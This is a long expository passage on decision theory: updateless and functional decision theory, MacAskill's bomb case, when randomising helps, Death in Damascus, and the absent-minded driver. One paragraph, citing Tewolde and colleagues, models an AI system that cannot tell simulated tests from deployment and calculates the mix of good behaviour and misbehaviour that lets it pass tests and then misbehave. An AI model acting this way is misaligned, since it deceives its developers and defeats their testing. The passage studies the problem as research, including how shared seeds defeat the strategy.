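Schwarz also suggests getting the benefits of refusal by changing what the agent wants. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse under CDT, and blackmailers will learn to leave them alone. Evolution may well have dealt with such problems this way. But this doesn't help an agent that cares only about money, and it would take an unusual kind of pride to make someone pay Omega.

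In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he has children and is miserable, even though he already exists. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and is better off. An updateless agent also has children if it counts the father as another instance of itself.

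### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) appeals to Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain of each action's outcome should choose the action with the highest utility. An agent who pays Omega violates this principle, even though it seems obvious.

In MacAskill's higher-stakes example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100, and Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right. Nobody else is left in the universe, and nothing like this will happen again. According to MacAskill, an agent that follows FDT takes Left and burns to death.

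In the comments, Dai pointed out that the description leaves out what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it would take Left, and the predictor would leave Left empty unless she made a mistake. The policy then has separate entries for "no bomb" and "bomb", and only the first affects the prediction, so an agent that sees a bomb should take Right under UDT, as under any other theory.

Suppose instead that the simulation did see a bomb. Now the entry for "bomb" determines the prediction. If that entry is Right, the agent almost always finds a bomb and pays $100. If it is Left, the agent almost always finds an empty box, which it takes for free, and burns to death once in 10²⁴ cases. If burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, the expected cost is about $100 for Right and D/10²⁴ dollars for Left. Left is therefore better ex ante unless D exceeds 10²⁶, in which case an agent following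 UDT takes Right too.

Demski defended the ex ante calculation in the same discussion, arguing that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it. MacAskill's own description includes the predictor's error rate, so it already implies a vast number of cases without a bomb, and Demski thinks a policy should get credit for those. This is a reasonable way to score policies, but it doesn't show that someone looking at the bomb has to care about the score.

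MacAskill also objected to scoring policies by the prior. He argued that if you prefer avocado sandwiches according to your prior, but then discover that you prefer hummus, you should surely have the hummus. Demski replied that the best policy also has you choose hummus in that case, because it specifies avocado if you discover that you prefer avocado and hummus if you discover that you prefer hummus.

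An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs can miss out on a favourable bet. For example, a predictor offers a bet on a fair coin in which the agent wins $2 on heads and owes $1 on tails. The predictor pays only agents who would pay after losing. If its reputation isn't at stake, an agent that follows the principle never pays after losing, so it never receives the $2. Agents who would pay gain 50 cents per bet on average.

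MacAskill can accept that it is good to be such an agent, because he evaluates acts and dispositions separately. On what he calls global CDT, the right act and the right character are each the one with the best effects, so defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. This explains much of the appeal of commitment without changing the verdicts on individual acts. Schmied objects that global CDT still fails in Nesov's version of the mugging, where the coin is deterministic and the agent has no warning. Once the agent knows the coin landed tails, even a disposition to pay has no good effects left.

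The dispute continues. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that critics overlook that the agent and the predictor depend on the same function, as two calculators both depend on addition. This explains why the prediction varies with the policy, but a critic can accept it and still ask why the agent should care about the prediction after seeing that it was wrong. In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a long argument against the theory.

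Dai partly agrees with the criticism, and thinks it works against applying UDT to humans in the version where the simulation also sees a bomb. People seem to have indexical values, meaning they care especially about whichever person they turn out to be. An updateless agent has no such values, because its utility function is defined over whole histories of the world and has no term for "me". In a 2023 post, Dai lists this first among the unsolved problems and is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track.

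### The cost of planning for everything

Even an agent that wants to follow the best policy has to find it first. Suppose that in each of n rounds it takes one of two actions and then observes a 0 or a 1. Its policy must specify an action for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 sequences of observations after which it might have to act, with two choices for each sequence.

| Rounds | Entries in a policy | Deterministic policies |
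|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10³⁰⁸ |

With |A| actions, |O| observations and a history of length n, there are roughly |A| raised to the power |O|ⁿ policies, so the time needed to check them all is double-exponential in n.

No shortcut works in every world, because a world could give a high payoff to one policy and a low payoff to all the others. An agent could then find the best policy only by checking. Shortcuts need assumptions, for instance that changing one entry has the same effect on the next observation whatever the other entries are. With that assumption, the agent can describe its world with far fewer numbers and improve its policy a little at a time. But like the agent stuck at $10, it may end up with a policy that no small change improves.

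Updating takes much less computation, since the agent only has to think about the situation it is in, and it often leads to the same choices, as with the urn. In the mugging it leads to a different choice, because what happens on heads depends on the policy's entry for tails. So the enormous search over policies is worth attempting only where something in the world responds to the agent's policy.

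A policy also can't cover everything the agent learns, even if it is written out as a complete table of responses. The agent can list some observations beforehand and decide how to respond to each; these are plannable. But the agent also learns from the calculations it does to choose a table. It may work out how accurate a predictor is likely to be, or how much one of its choices affects the others. These results are unplanned observations, which influence what the agent does although the table has no entries for them.

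The agent could add entries for such results, but it would then have to choose a larger table, which would take more calculation and produce more results without entries. At some point it has to stop adding entries and respond to what it has worked out, so in practice every updateless agent updates on something.

### Which state of knowledge?

The point at which the agent stops updating can therefore change whether it should pay in the mugging. A reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives money to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega also gives $100, and that the agent's prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is p. Paying Omega is then worth 45(1 − p) and refusing is worth 100p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%.

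Other readers objected that No-mega is irrelevant once Omega has appeared. An updateless agent can't use this argument, because its reason for paying Omega is that it doesn't dismiss possibilities that didn't happen. Unlike an agent that updates, it has to argue that No-mega was improbable from the start.

The agent's starting beliefs can be defined in several ways. Meacham considers using the beliefs the agent actually had first, but finds this arbitrary. He prefers the beliefs the agent ought to have without any evidence, and also mentions the initial beliefs of an ideal person in its situation. Philosophers disagree about whether there is only one reasonable set of beliefs to hold without evidence. If there are several, two agents with the same evidence and values could give Omega different answers.

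The problem is harder when the coin is a mathematical fact. Omega might ask for $10 if some distant digit of π is odd, and an agent with enough time can work out the digit. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes that the agent first think briefly and choose a policy for using its later conclusions, then think for much longer and apply that policy. If the first stage is too short to work out the digit, the agent will come to favour paying, provided its early beliefs are otherwise sensible.

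The difficulty lies in that proviso. A shorter first stage lets the agent pay in more cases, because it can work out fewer digits in that time, but it must then choose its policy using cruder beliefs. Demski later warned that an agent that stops updating too early may let beings that don't exist control what it does, while one that stops too late misses chances to cooperate.

Martín Soto replied that no general method can find the right stopping point. An agent can know which information it would be better to ignore only if it has already thought about that information, and so updated on it, or if it was lucky in its prior. Dai also lists this among the open problems in the 2023 post, and adds that it isn't clear how to make even the most obvious version of the idea work.

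## When tossing a coin can raise expected utility

In Garrabrant's A-or-B game, the numbered copies gain nothing by tossing a coin, but copies without numbers can win only if each tosses one. Yet there is a simple and very general argument that tossing a coin can never raise expected utility, so at least one of its premises must be false for copies without numbers.

### The argument against randomising

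In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) imagines a driver deciding whether to run a stop sign on an empty road. An officer is watching with probability 0.1, and a fine has a utility of −20. Running the sign therefore has an expected utility of −2, while stopping has a utility of −1. Letting a fair coin decide has an expected utility of −1.5, and a biased coin gives some other value between −2 and −1, so the driver should just stop.

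In general, let p(s) be the probability of a state of the world s, U(a, s) the utility of act a in that state, and δ(a) the probability that the coin selects a. The value of tossing the coin is

V(δ) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ δ(a) U(a, s) = Σₐ δ(a) V(a),

where V(a) is the expected utility of simply doing a. The numbers δ(a) add up to 1, so V(δ) is a weighted average of the values of the acts and can't exceed the highest of them. It equals the highest only if every act the coin might select is tied for best. In that case, as Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out, the agent may toss a coin but never has to.

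Icard also gives a version that doesn't depend on expected utility. A value function V is convex if, for any two options δ₁ and δ₂ and any r between 0 and 1,

V(rδ₁ + (1 − r)δ₂) ≤ rV(δ₁) + (1 − r)V(δ₂).

If the value function V is convex, a lottery between two options is worth no more than the weighted average of their values. Every randomised option is a lottery over deterministic ones, so some deterministic option is at least as good. Expected utility meets this condition because it values a lottery at exactly the weighted average. Tossing a coin can therefore be strictly better than every deterministic option only if V is not convex.

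When the argument uses expected utility, it has four premises:

- The agent has a probability for every state of the world and ranks its options by expected utility.
- The state doesn't depend on which option the agent chooses, or on how the coin lands.
- An act has the same utility in a given state whether the agent chose it outright or let a coin choose it.
- A coin can only select among things the agent could have chosen outright.

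Zollman describes people for whom the first or third premise fails. A traveller who knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70% might judge each flight by its lowest expected utility over that range, and a toss between two flights can then score higher than either. She would not want to be told how the coin landed, because by her own measure at least one of the bookings is worse than the toss. In another case, a host thinks a guest greedy for taking the large cookie and falsely modest for taking the small one, but approves of a guest who tosses a coin to choose. Neither case resembles the copies' problem, because an updateless agent has a single prior and nobody rewards the copies for tossing.

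Yudkowsky (2008), in *Worse Than Random*, drew a sweeping conclusion from this kind of reasoning: "randomness hath no power". His main example is a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. Entering combinations at random is better than repeatedly entering 0-0-0-0, but working through them in order is better still because it never repeats one. It takes about 80,000 tries on average, compared with 160,000 for random entry. Yudkowsky argues that randomness helps only when a deterministic method does worse than chance, and that anyone who knows this can usually use that knowledge to design a better deterministic method. He allows exceptions for adversaries and for cases where using the knowledge would take too much computation.

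The first half of this diagnosis is true of copies without numbers, whose deterministic policies do worse than choosing at random. But knowing this doesn't help them design a better deterministic policy, because both copies would still choose the same action.

### What separate coins add

Suppose two copies of a searcher are looking for a lost dog. The dog is in the wood with probability 0.6 and in the field with probability 0.4, and a copy that looks in the right place finds it. The copies have the same information and can't talk, so any deterministic policy sends them both to the same place. They find the dog with probability 0.6 if they both go to the wood and 0.4 if they both go to the field, but they would be certain to find it if they split up.

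A shared coin doesn't help. If one toss sends both copies to the wood with probability q and to the field otherwise, they find the dog with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is never more than 0.6. This is a mixed strategy, so the argument against randomising applies in full.

Now suppose each copy makes its own draw and goes to the wood with probability p. Both go to the wood with probability p², both go to the field with probability (1 − p)², and they split up with probability 2p(1 − p). The chance of finding the dog is therefore

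V(p) = 0.6p² + 0.4(1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p).

This reaches its maximum of 0.76 at p = 0.6. The private coins have raised the chance of success by 16 percentage points.

The same calculation shows when private coins help in general. Let a be the utility if both copies choose A, b the utility if both choose B, and m the average utility of the two ways of choosing differently. Then

V(p) = ap² + b(1 − p)² + 2mp(1 − p).

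This is a weighted average of a, b and m. If a or b is the largest of the three, no coin can beat the policy that produces it. If m is larger than both, the best probability of choosing A is

p = (m − b) / (2m − a − b),

and this is strictly better than either deterministic policy. So private coins are worth having exactly when the copies do better by acting differently than by acting alike in either way.

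The false premise is that a coin can only select among things the agent could have chosen outright. No lottery over "both to the wood" and "both to the field" can produce "one to the wood and one to the field". Zollman makes the same point about a driver who can't remember which turning comes next, and describes the driver's coin as a victory for randomisation but not really for "mixing", because it makes possible an outcome that no deterministic strategy can reach.

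The argument against randomising still applies to each copy's choice considered alone, even though tossing a coin improves the policy they share. Suppose the other copy goes to the wood with probability 0.6. If this copy goes to the wood, the two find the dog with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. If it goes to the field, they find the dog with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. Taking the other's behaviour as given, it has no reason to toss a coin. But if both copies reason this way and go to the wood without tossing one, their chance of finding the dog drops from 0.76 to 0.6.

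This indifference also removes one of Zollman's general worries about randomising, that an agent who strictly prefers the toss to its possible results will want to toss again after the coin lands. A copy whose coin has sent it to the wood still has a 76% chance of success, the same chance it would have had if the coin had sent it to the field.

### Tossing the coins in advance

V(p) contains p² because both copies use the same entry of the policy. The degree rises with the number of times the agent can use an entry in one run. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which a player can pass through one information set three times. It gets 1 for continuing every time, 10 for continuing twice and then stopping, and nothing for stopping earlier. If it continues with probability c on each pass, the ex ante value is

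c³ + 10c²(1 − c).

Always continuing is worth 1 and always stopping is worth 0, but continuing with probability 20/27 is worth about 1.83.

Drawing an action afresh at each decision can differ from drawing all the actions beforehand only if a run can reach the same information set twice. Suppose the agent draws an action for each information set at the start, lists the results, and follows the list. This turns its behavioural strategy into a mixed one. If no run reaches the same information set twice, the agent uses each item on the list at most once, so the timing of the draws doesn't matter. If a run does reach an information set twice, the agent takes the same listed action both times, whereas fresh draws might have given different ones.

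It follows that some pure strategy is optimal when there is no absentmindedness, a result that Tewolde and colleagues credit to Isbell's 1957 paper. In that case, the agent can replace any behavioural strategy with a list drawn at random in advance. The value of doing so is a weighted average of the values of the possible lists, so at least one list must do at least as well as the average. The numbered copies therefore don't need a coin, and neither does the owner of the key if there is no thief to fool.

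Kuhn's theorem, from 1953, gives the condition under which mixed and behavioural strategies are interchangeable. In the discussion of cousin_it's post, the commenter badger states that each mixed strategy has a matching behavioural strategy, and vice versa, if and only if recall is perfect. Two strategies match if each leaf of the tree is equally likely under both. The example of the key's owner shows how this can fail, since separate tosses can't coordinate the two choices of drawer.

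| The agent's memory | Can a mixed strategy always match a behavioural one? | Can a behavioural strategy always match a mixed one? | Can randomising beat every pure strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Imperfect recall without absentmindedness | Yes | No | No |
| Absentmindedness | No | No | Yes, in some problems |

The last column applies to a single player, or to instances that share one utility function, in a tree whose chance probabilities don't depend on the policy. Icard finds that the first kind of match can also fail for an agent with a small fixed memory, which gives such agents another reason to randomise.

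### Agents with and without a coin

A behavioural strategy is only useful if the agent can carry it out, and Garrabrant at first doubted that a deterministic agent could. cousin_it replied that an absent-minded driver could surely flip a coin at each junction. Garrabrant agreed after noticing that decision points in one information set can be different situations, as long as the agent can't tell them apart when it acts, so a coin can land differently at each.

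Garrabrant then proposed distinguishing a deterministic agent, "dUDT", from one that can randomise, "rUDT". An rUDT agent is a dUDT agent with a fair coin that it can flip any number of times without penalty. In a decision tree, this adds a third option, "toss", which leads to a chance node. The result of the toss is an observation like any other, so "A on heads, B on tails" is a deterministic policy that takes this observation as its input. The copies win half the time because that is how often their coins give them different observations.

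Garrabrant said he did not know which of the two a human is. cousin_it kept randomness in the model by default, reasoning that one can always take it out. Garrabrant suggested labelling each information set to show whether the agent can randomise there.

### Predictors that can't foresee the coin

Garrabrant used a problem to show the difference. Omega simulates the agent and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it predicts the agent won't pick. A deterministic agent never gets the dollar. If the agent instead picks the left box with probability p, and Omega knows p but can't foresee the draw, Omega will predict the likelier box and put the dollar in the other. The agent then gets the dollar with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Tossing a fair coin maximises this probability, at 1/2.

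This case violates the premise that the state doesn't depend on the agent's choice. For any fixed location of the dollar, the value of tossing a coin is still a weighted average of the options' values, but the location changes with the policy. The resulting value function also violates Icard's inequality, since an even lottery between two worthless options is worth half a dollar.

If Omega instead runs the simulation once and lets it make its own random draw, the agent gets the dollar whenever its pick differs from the simulation's. If the two draws are independent, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), as in the A-or-B game, with the simulation as the other copy. But computers usually produce "random" numbers by calculating a sequence from a starting number called a seed. If the simulation has the same seed as the agent and is at the same point in the sequence, it makes the same pick,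 even if the sequence looks random. The seed then works as a shared coin, and the agent never gets the dollar.

Randomising isn't useful against every predictor. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction is itself a random draw from the agent's policy. Taking one box pays 10 if the predictor expected it and 0 otherwise, and taking both always pays 5 more. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the value of its policy is

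p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

The squared terms cancel, and the best policy is to take one box every time. Newcomb's predictor rewards an agent for predictably taking one box, so the agent gains nothing by randomising.

### Death in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, a problem devised by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, you have a reason to hide your choice. Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you die if you and Death are in the same city. Death chose his city yesterday by predicting where you would go, and he is never wrong.

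Arif Ahmed added a coin to the story in 2014, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) gives it exact values. Your life is worth $1,000, travel is free, and a stranger offers to sell you a coin for $1. Death can foresee whether you will buy the coin, but not how it will land. You are certain to die without the coin but survive half the time with it, so an updateless agent buys it, for an expected value of $500 − $1 = $499.

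Under the versions of CDT that Soares and Levinstein discuss, you shouldn't toss the coin. Suppose you think Death is in Damascus with probability d. Your choice can't move him, so staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − d) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × d. At least one of these is $500 or more, while the coin is worth $499 whatever d is. This is the same argument against randomising as before, applied to a state that the agent treats as fixed.

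A causal decision theorist may answer that an agent who can't settle on either city will end up undecided, and that something in its mind will then break the tie as unpredictably as a coin. Whether this saves the agent depends on what Death can foresee, as Schwarz (2017), in *Dicing with death*, points out. With 10 for survival, 0 for death and a fee f for the coin, the average payoffs are:

| What Death can foresee | Mental tie-break | Bought coin |
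|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − f |
| Only the coin | 5 | −f |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − f |
| Both | 0 | −f |

In the first two cases the agent should keep its money. Buying the coin is better only if Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin, which is the case Ahmed had in mind. If Death can foresee both, neither method helps.

Schwarz also defends CDT in Ahmed's case. If you are sure that you will toss the coin, Death can't have known where it would send you, so going straight to Aleppo gives you the same even chance without the fee. Schwarz illustrates this by supposing that the fee is the loss of your arms. But if you are sure that you will go straight to Aleppo, you should stay in Damascus. No choice is stable under CDT, and Schwarz suggests that the theory may have no verdict here. Schwarz's argument explains why the coin doesn't seem worth the fee to someone about to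 toss it. It doesn't help an agent survive, because Death foresees this reasoning too and will be waiting in Aleppo for an agent that decides against the toss and goes there.

Zollman observes that the agent's own uncertainty is only a side effect in this problem. Going to Aleppo for certain would do just as well if Death couldn't predict it. A 1949 paper by Richard Bellman and David Blackwell gives a practical example from poker. In Zollman's simplified version, your opponent's card is face up and shows 0.5, and yours is a hidden number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. When your card is the lower one, you should bluff half the time. You could decide by tossing a coin, or you could bluff on every card below 0.25 and check on every card from 0.25 to 0.5. The second policy is deterministic, but even an opponent who knows it in full can't tell when you are bluffing, because your choice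 depends on a private observation of your card.

### Learning to be unpredictable

Bell and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn such policies by trial and error when its rewards depend on its policy as well as on what it does at a given moment. For example, other drivers may cut off self-driving cars more often once they know that the cars are cautious.

Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly take whichever looks best. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, under which every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that it follows that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which gives a reward of 5, while taking one box gives 10. In Death in Damascus, where survival is worth 10, the only ratifiable policy is to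 choose each city half the time. This is also the best policy, with an expected reward of 5.

Even then, the learner may not settle on a policy. One common type usually takes the action that looks best but occasionally experiments, so it never mixes evenly and can't settle on any policy. Another type gives each action a probability that rises with its estimated reward, and slowly becomes more selective. Bell and colleagues tested this second type on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, so the best policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. It reliably learned that policy if it became selective slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-action problem in which this type of learner almost never settles on a policy, although mixing evenly is ratifiable.

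The best policy can randomise between two actions even when one always gives more utility. In another of their examples, the first action gives 1 more unit of utility than the second under every policy, but both give much less if the policy is far from an even mix. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time. A learner that compares the two actions will keep making the first more likely, and so move away from this policy.

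Later research on simulation studies similar problems in which the rules are known. Tewolde and colleagues consider an AI system that its developer may test in simulation before deploying it. The system can't distinguish a test from deployment, so both belong to one information set. Once deployed, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well, but if it misbehaves in a test it gets nothing and the game ends. Suppose the developer runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the system passes, a second with probability 4/5. If the system behaves well with probability g each time, its ex ante value is

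(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(g + 10(1 − g)).

The first bracket is the chance of reaching deployment. Expected utility is 2 if the system always misbehaves, 1 if it always behaves well, and about 2.43 if it behaves well about 55% of the time. The system gains from randomising only if it makes a fresh draw on each occasion. If the developer gives every test the same seed as the deployed system and restarts it from the same point, the draws are identical, and the system can't get more than 2.

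Tewolde and colleagues search for good policies by directly adjusting the probabilities to raise the ex ante value, instead of learning a separate value for each action. This approach reached the best possible value in the reported cases where they knew it. They also constructed a problem in which it gets stuck at a policy far worse than the best.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a simulator that incurs a cost for each simulation and can't predict the other player's random draws. In one of its games, the other player can betray the simulator every time, or just rarely enough that a simulator who checks by simulating will still trust it. If the simulator trusts without checking, the other player does better to betray it every time, which makes checking worthwhile if the cost is low enough. But if the simulator always checks, the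 other player betrays it only rarely, and checking is no longer worth the cost. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium the simulator also randomises whether it runs the simulation.

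## The absent-minded driver

A single person can need a coin for the same reason as two copies without numbers. Piccione and Rubinstein give the example of a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first motorway exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he can't turn back and spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

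*Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, points out that only the driver's poor memory links his two choices. Nobody predicts or copies him. Yet theorists have disagreed about the problem since 1997, because the plan he makes in the bar seems to become a mistake as soon as he reaches an exit.

### The plan and the second thoughts

In the bar the calculation is easy. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is therefore worth

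V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so V is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The driver could carry out this plan by rolling a die at each exit and leaving on a 1 or a 2. If he cannot randomise, his best plan is to continue at every exit, which never gets him home and is worth 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein find the puzzle strongest when the driver can't randomise. Suppose he has decided to continue, and reaches an exit. His plan takes him past both exits, so he gives a probability of 1/2 to being at each. Leaving now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, twice the payoff of going on to the motel. But if he leaves at exits, he can't have passed one already, so he must be at the first exit and should continue after all. The same reasoning then starts again.

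The driver has learned nothing that would obviously justify changing his plan. He knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles. One is that an agent needn't reconsider an optimal plan unless its information or preferences change. The other is that an agent should always maximise expected utility given its current beliefs.

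A die doesn't remove the conflict. Let α be the probability the driver gives to being at the first exit. If he can now choose p afresh for this exit and any later one, he expects

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

He always reaches the first exit, and under his plan he reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so α = 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. With this α, the expression is highest at p = 1/3, which seems to be worth 9/5, while keeping to the plan is worth 8/5. He now wants to leave two-thirds of the time instead of the third he planned.

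This calculation changes p but keeps the α from the old plan. A driver who continues only a third of the time reaches the second exit less often, so α should rise to 3/4, and then p = 1/3 is no longer best. The only plan he would not revise further is p = 4/9.

He could instead let α change along with p inside the calculation. Substituting α = 1/(1 + p) gives

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p),

which is highest at p ≈ 0.53, with a value of about 1.67. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that this is the right formula for an evidential decision theorist who accepts that value of α, because choosing p now is evidence of choosing p at every exit.

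All the revised plans promise more than the original when the driver is at an exit, but they pay less over a whole journey if he uses them at both exits:

| What the driver does | p | Value he expects at an exit | Average payoff per journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the plan | 2/3 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Revises the plan once | 1/3 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Revises it until he has no reason to change | 4/9 | 1.64 | 1.19 |
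| Lets α change with p | 0.53 | 1.67 | 1.28 |

### One journey, two exits

Critics of the 0.53 answer say its formula counts some journeys twice. Suppose the driver makes 900 journeys with p = 2/3. On 300 of them he leaves at the first exit and gets nothing. On 200 he gets home, and on 400 he ends up at the motel. His total payoff is 800 + 400 = 1,200, or 4/3 per journey.

Over these journeys he reaches 1,500 exits, counting the first exit 900 times and the second 600 times. An average over exits includes each journey's payoff once for every exit he reaches on it, so the 600 journeys that reach the second exit count twice, and the average is 2,400/1,500 = 1.6. If he tosses a fair coin at each exit instead, he reaches only 1,350 exits, and the average over exits rises to 2,250/1,350, or about 1.67. By this measure he seems to do better, although his total payoff over the 900 journeys falls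 to 1,125.

In general, the formula equals 2V(p)/(1 + p), where 1 + p is the average number of exits the driver reaches per journey. Maximising it favours leaving early, because the driver then reaches fewer exits.

This doesn't mean that α is wrong. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, describe a case in which it gives good advice. A passenger with the same poor memory sits in a car that continues with probability 1/2 at each exit. Before the journey and again at every exit, someone offers the passenger a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start this has a probability of 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, the passenger gives probability 2/3 to being at the first and 1/3 to being at the second. The probability that the car will pass both is now

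2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3,

so the ticket gains about $3.33. The passenger should refuse the ticket at the start and accept it at an exit, despite knowing from the start that the car will reach one.

One can check this advice without using α. Suppose the passenger buys a ticket at every exit. Half the time this means one losing ticket, a quarter of the time two losing tickets, and a quarter of the time two winning ones. The average gain is

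½ × (−$30) + ¼ × (−$60) + ¼ × $140 = $5.

Buying at every exit is therefore a good policy. The passenger may hold two tickets, so a journey that passes two exits counts twice for the passenger, whereas the driver gets home only once however many exits he passes.

### Controlling only the present choice

One can also use α without abandoning the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver's considerations in the bar and at an exit differ but are not inconsistent. At either exit, he can determine only what he does there, though he knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other.

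Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability q at any exit, and considers continuing with probability p at this one. His expected payoff is

[4p(1 − q) + pq + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q) = (4p + 4q − 6pq) / (1 + q).

He does best to continue for certain if q is below 2/3, and to leave for certain if q is above 2/3. He therefore has a reason to depart from what he expects himself to do unless q = 2/3.

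The plan therefore passes the test. With q = 2/3 and α = 3/5, leaving is worth

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.

If he continues from the first exit, he will leave at the second with probability 1/3 and go on to the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

Exiting and continuing are equally good for the driver, as the options were for each copy searching for the dog, so he may as well choose by rolling the die.

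Piccione and Rubinstein had worked out the same test, after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson, but they don't accept it as the only reasonable one. In their reply to the commentators, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why the driver should regard a change of mind as a single event that has no bearing on what he will do at the next exit, where he will face identical circumstances. Arbital's entry makes a similar objection, though it concedes that Aumann and his co-authors at least ignore the link between the two choices consistently.

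Schwarz raises a different difficulty in the 2008 draft. The driver is indifferent only if he is sure that q is 2/3, but it is unclear how he can be sure of that if he knows he will be indifferent at every exit. Remembering his plan would resolve the difficulty, since he could expect to follow it, but the difficulty remains if he has to work out q from his present preferences.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, goes further and rejects the original description of the problem. He argues that no route through a decision tree should pass through the same information set twice. His alternative has two agents with the same payoff, and chance decides which of them will face the first exit. Each agent acts at most once in a journey and may not act at all, so an agent learns something from being called on to act. If both agents continue with probability p, the ordinary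 rule for conditional probability implies that an agent called on to act is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + p).

In the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Half the time the one who continues comes first and the pair get home, so this equilibrium has an expected value of 2, which the driver can't achieve with a single policy. Piccione and Rubinstein also find it hard to believe that anyone at an exit would think of himself as two independent people.

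They offer a variant in which the driver clearly controls his later choices. At each exit, a program calculates the rational probability p of continuing. The driver can type Y to follow it, or N to replace the program with one that uses a different probability at this exit and any later one. If the program's answer is 2/3 and he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, he will sometimes prefer to type N. For example, a replacement that continues with probability 1/3 seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for typing Y.

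But a driver who would type N will do so at the first exit, so he uses the replacement for the whole journey and averages 1. His estimate of 1.8 assumed a 2/5 chance that he had already typed Y and passed an exit, which never happens under this policy. Typing N is still not a good policy, even though the variant gives him control over later exits.

### A policy for random strings

Dai thinks the driver should remember the plan, or work it out again at each exit, and follow it. In Dai's updateless solution, the driver's decision program S takes a random string as input. The world program contains two such strings, i for the first exit and j for the second. If S returns "leave" on i, the payoff is 0. If it returns "continue" on i and "leave" on j, the payoff is 4. If it returns "continue" on both, the payoff is 1. S computes the average payoff over all possible pairs of strings, which is highest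 when it returns "leave" on a third of the strings.

If the driver rolls a die at each exit, there are 36 equally likely pairs of rolls. Under the policy "leave on 1 or 2", he leaves at the first exit in 12 of them, gets home in 8 and ends up at the motel in 16. The average payoff is (8 × 4 + 16 × 1)/36 = 4/3. The rolls are observations, just as the copies' coin tosses were. If he rolled once in the bar and used the result at both exits, he would never get home, and the same policy would have an average payoff of only 2/3.

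It doesn't matter which third of the strings S selects, since any two faces of the die would do equally well. But S has to choose the whole mapping at once, or it could have the same trouble with ties as the numbered copies had under UDT1.0.

The calculation never uses α. Dai regards this as both a strength and a weakness, because the method gives the right act but does not account for the uncertainty the driver seems to have about where he is.

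Dai objects that Aumann, Hart and Perry never explain why the driver shouldn't just carry out the plan. Their test is more complicated and has two other drawbacks. If the driver can't randomise, no choice passes it, although "always continue" is still the best plan. Several choices may also pass when only one is best.

The second drawback can lower the driver's payoff. Suppose someone at each exit offers him 1.5 to end his journey there. If he plans to refuse and keep to p = 2/3, he values the journey at 1.6 when he reaches an exit, so refusing passes the test. Accepting also passes. A driver who expects to accept everywhere knows that he is at the first exit, and he gains nothing by driving on, because he would accept 1.5 at the second exit instead of trying for the 4 available there. Accepting is worth 1.5 per journey and refusing only 4/3, so a driver who looks at one choice at a time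 may keep refusing even though accepting is the better policy.

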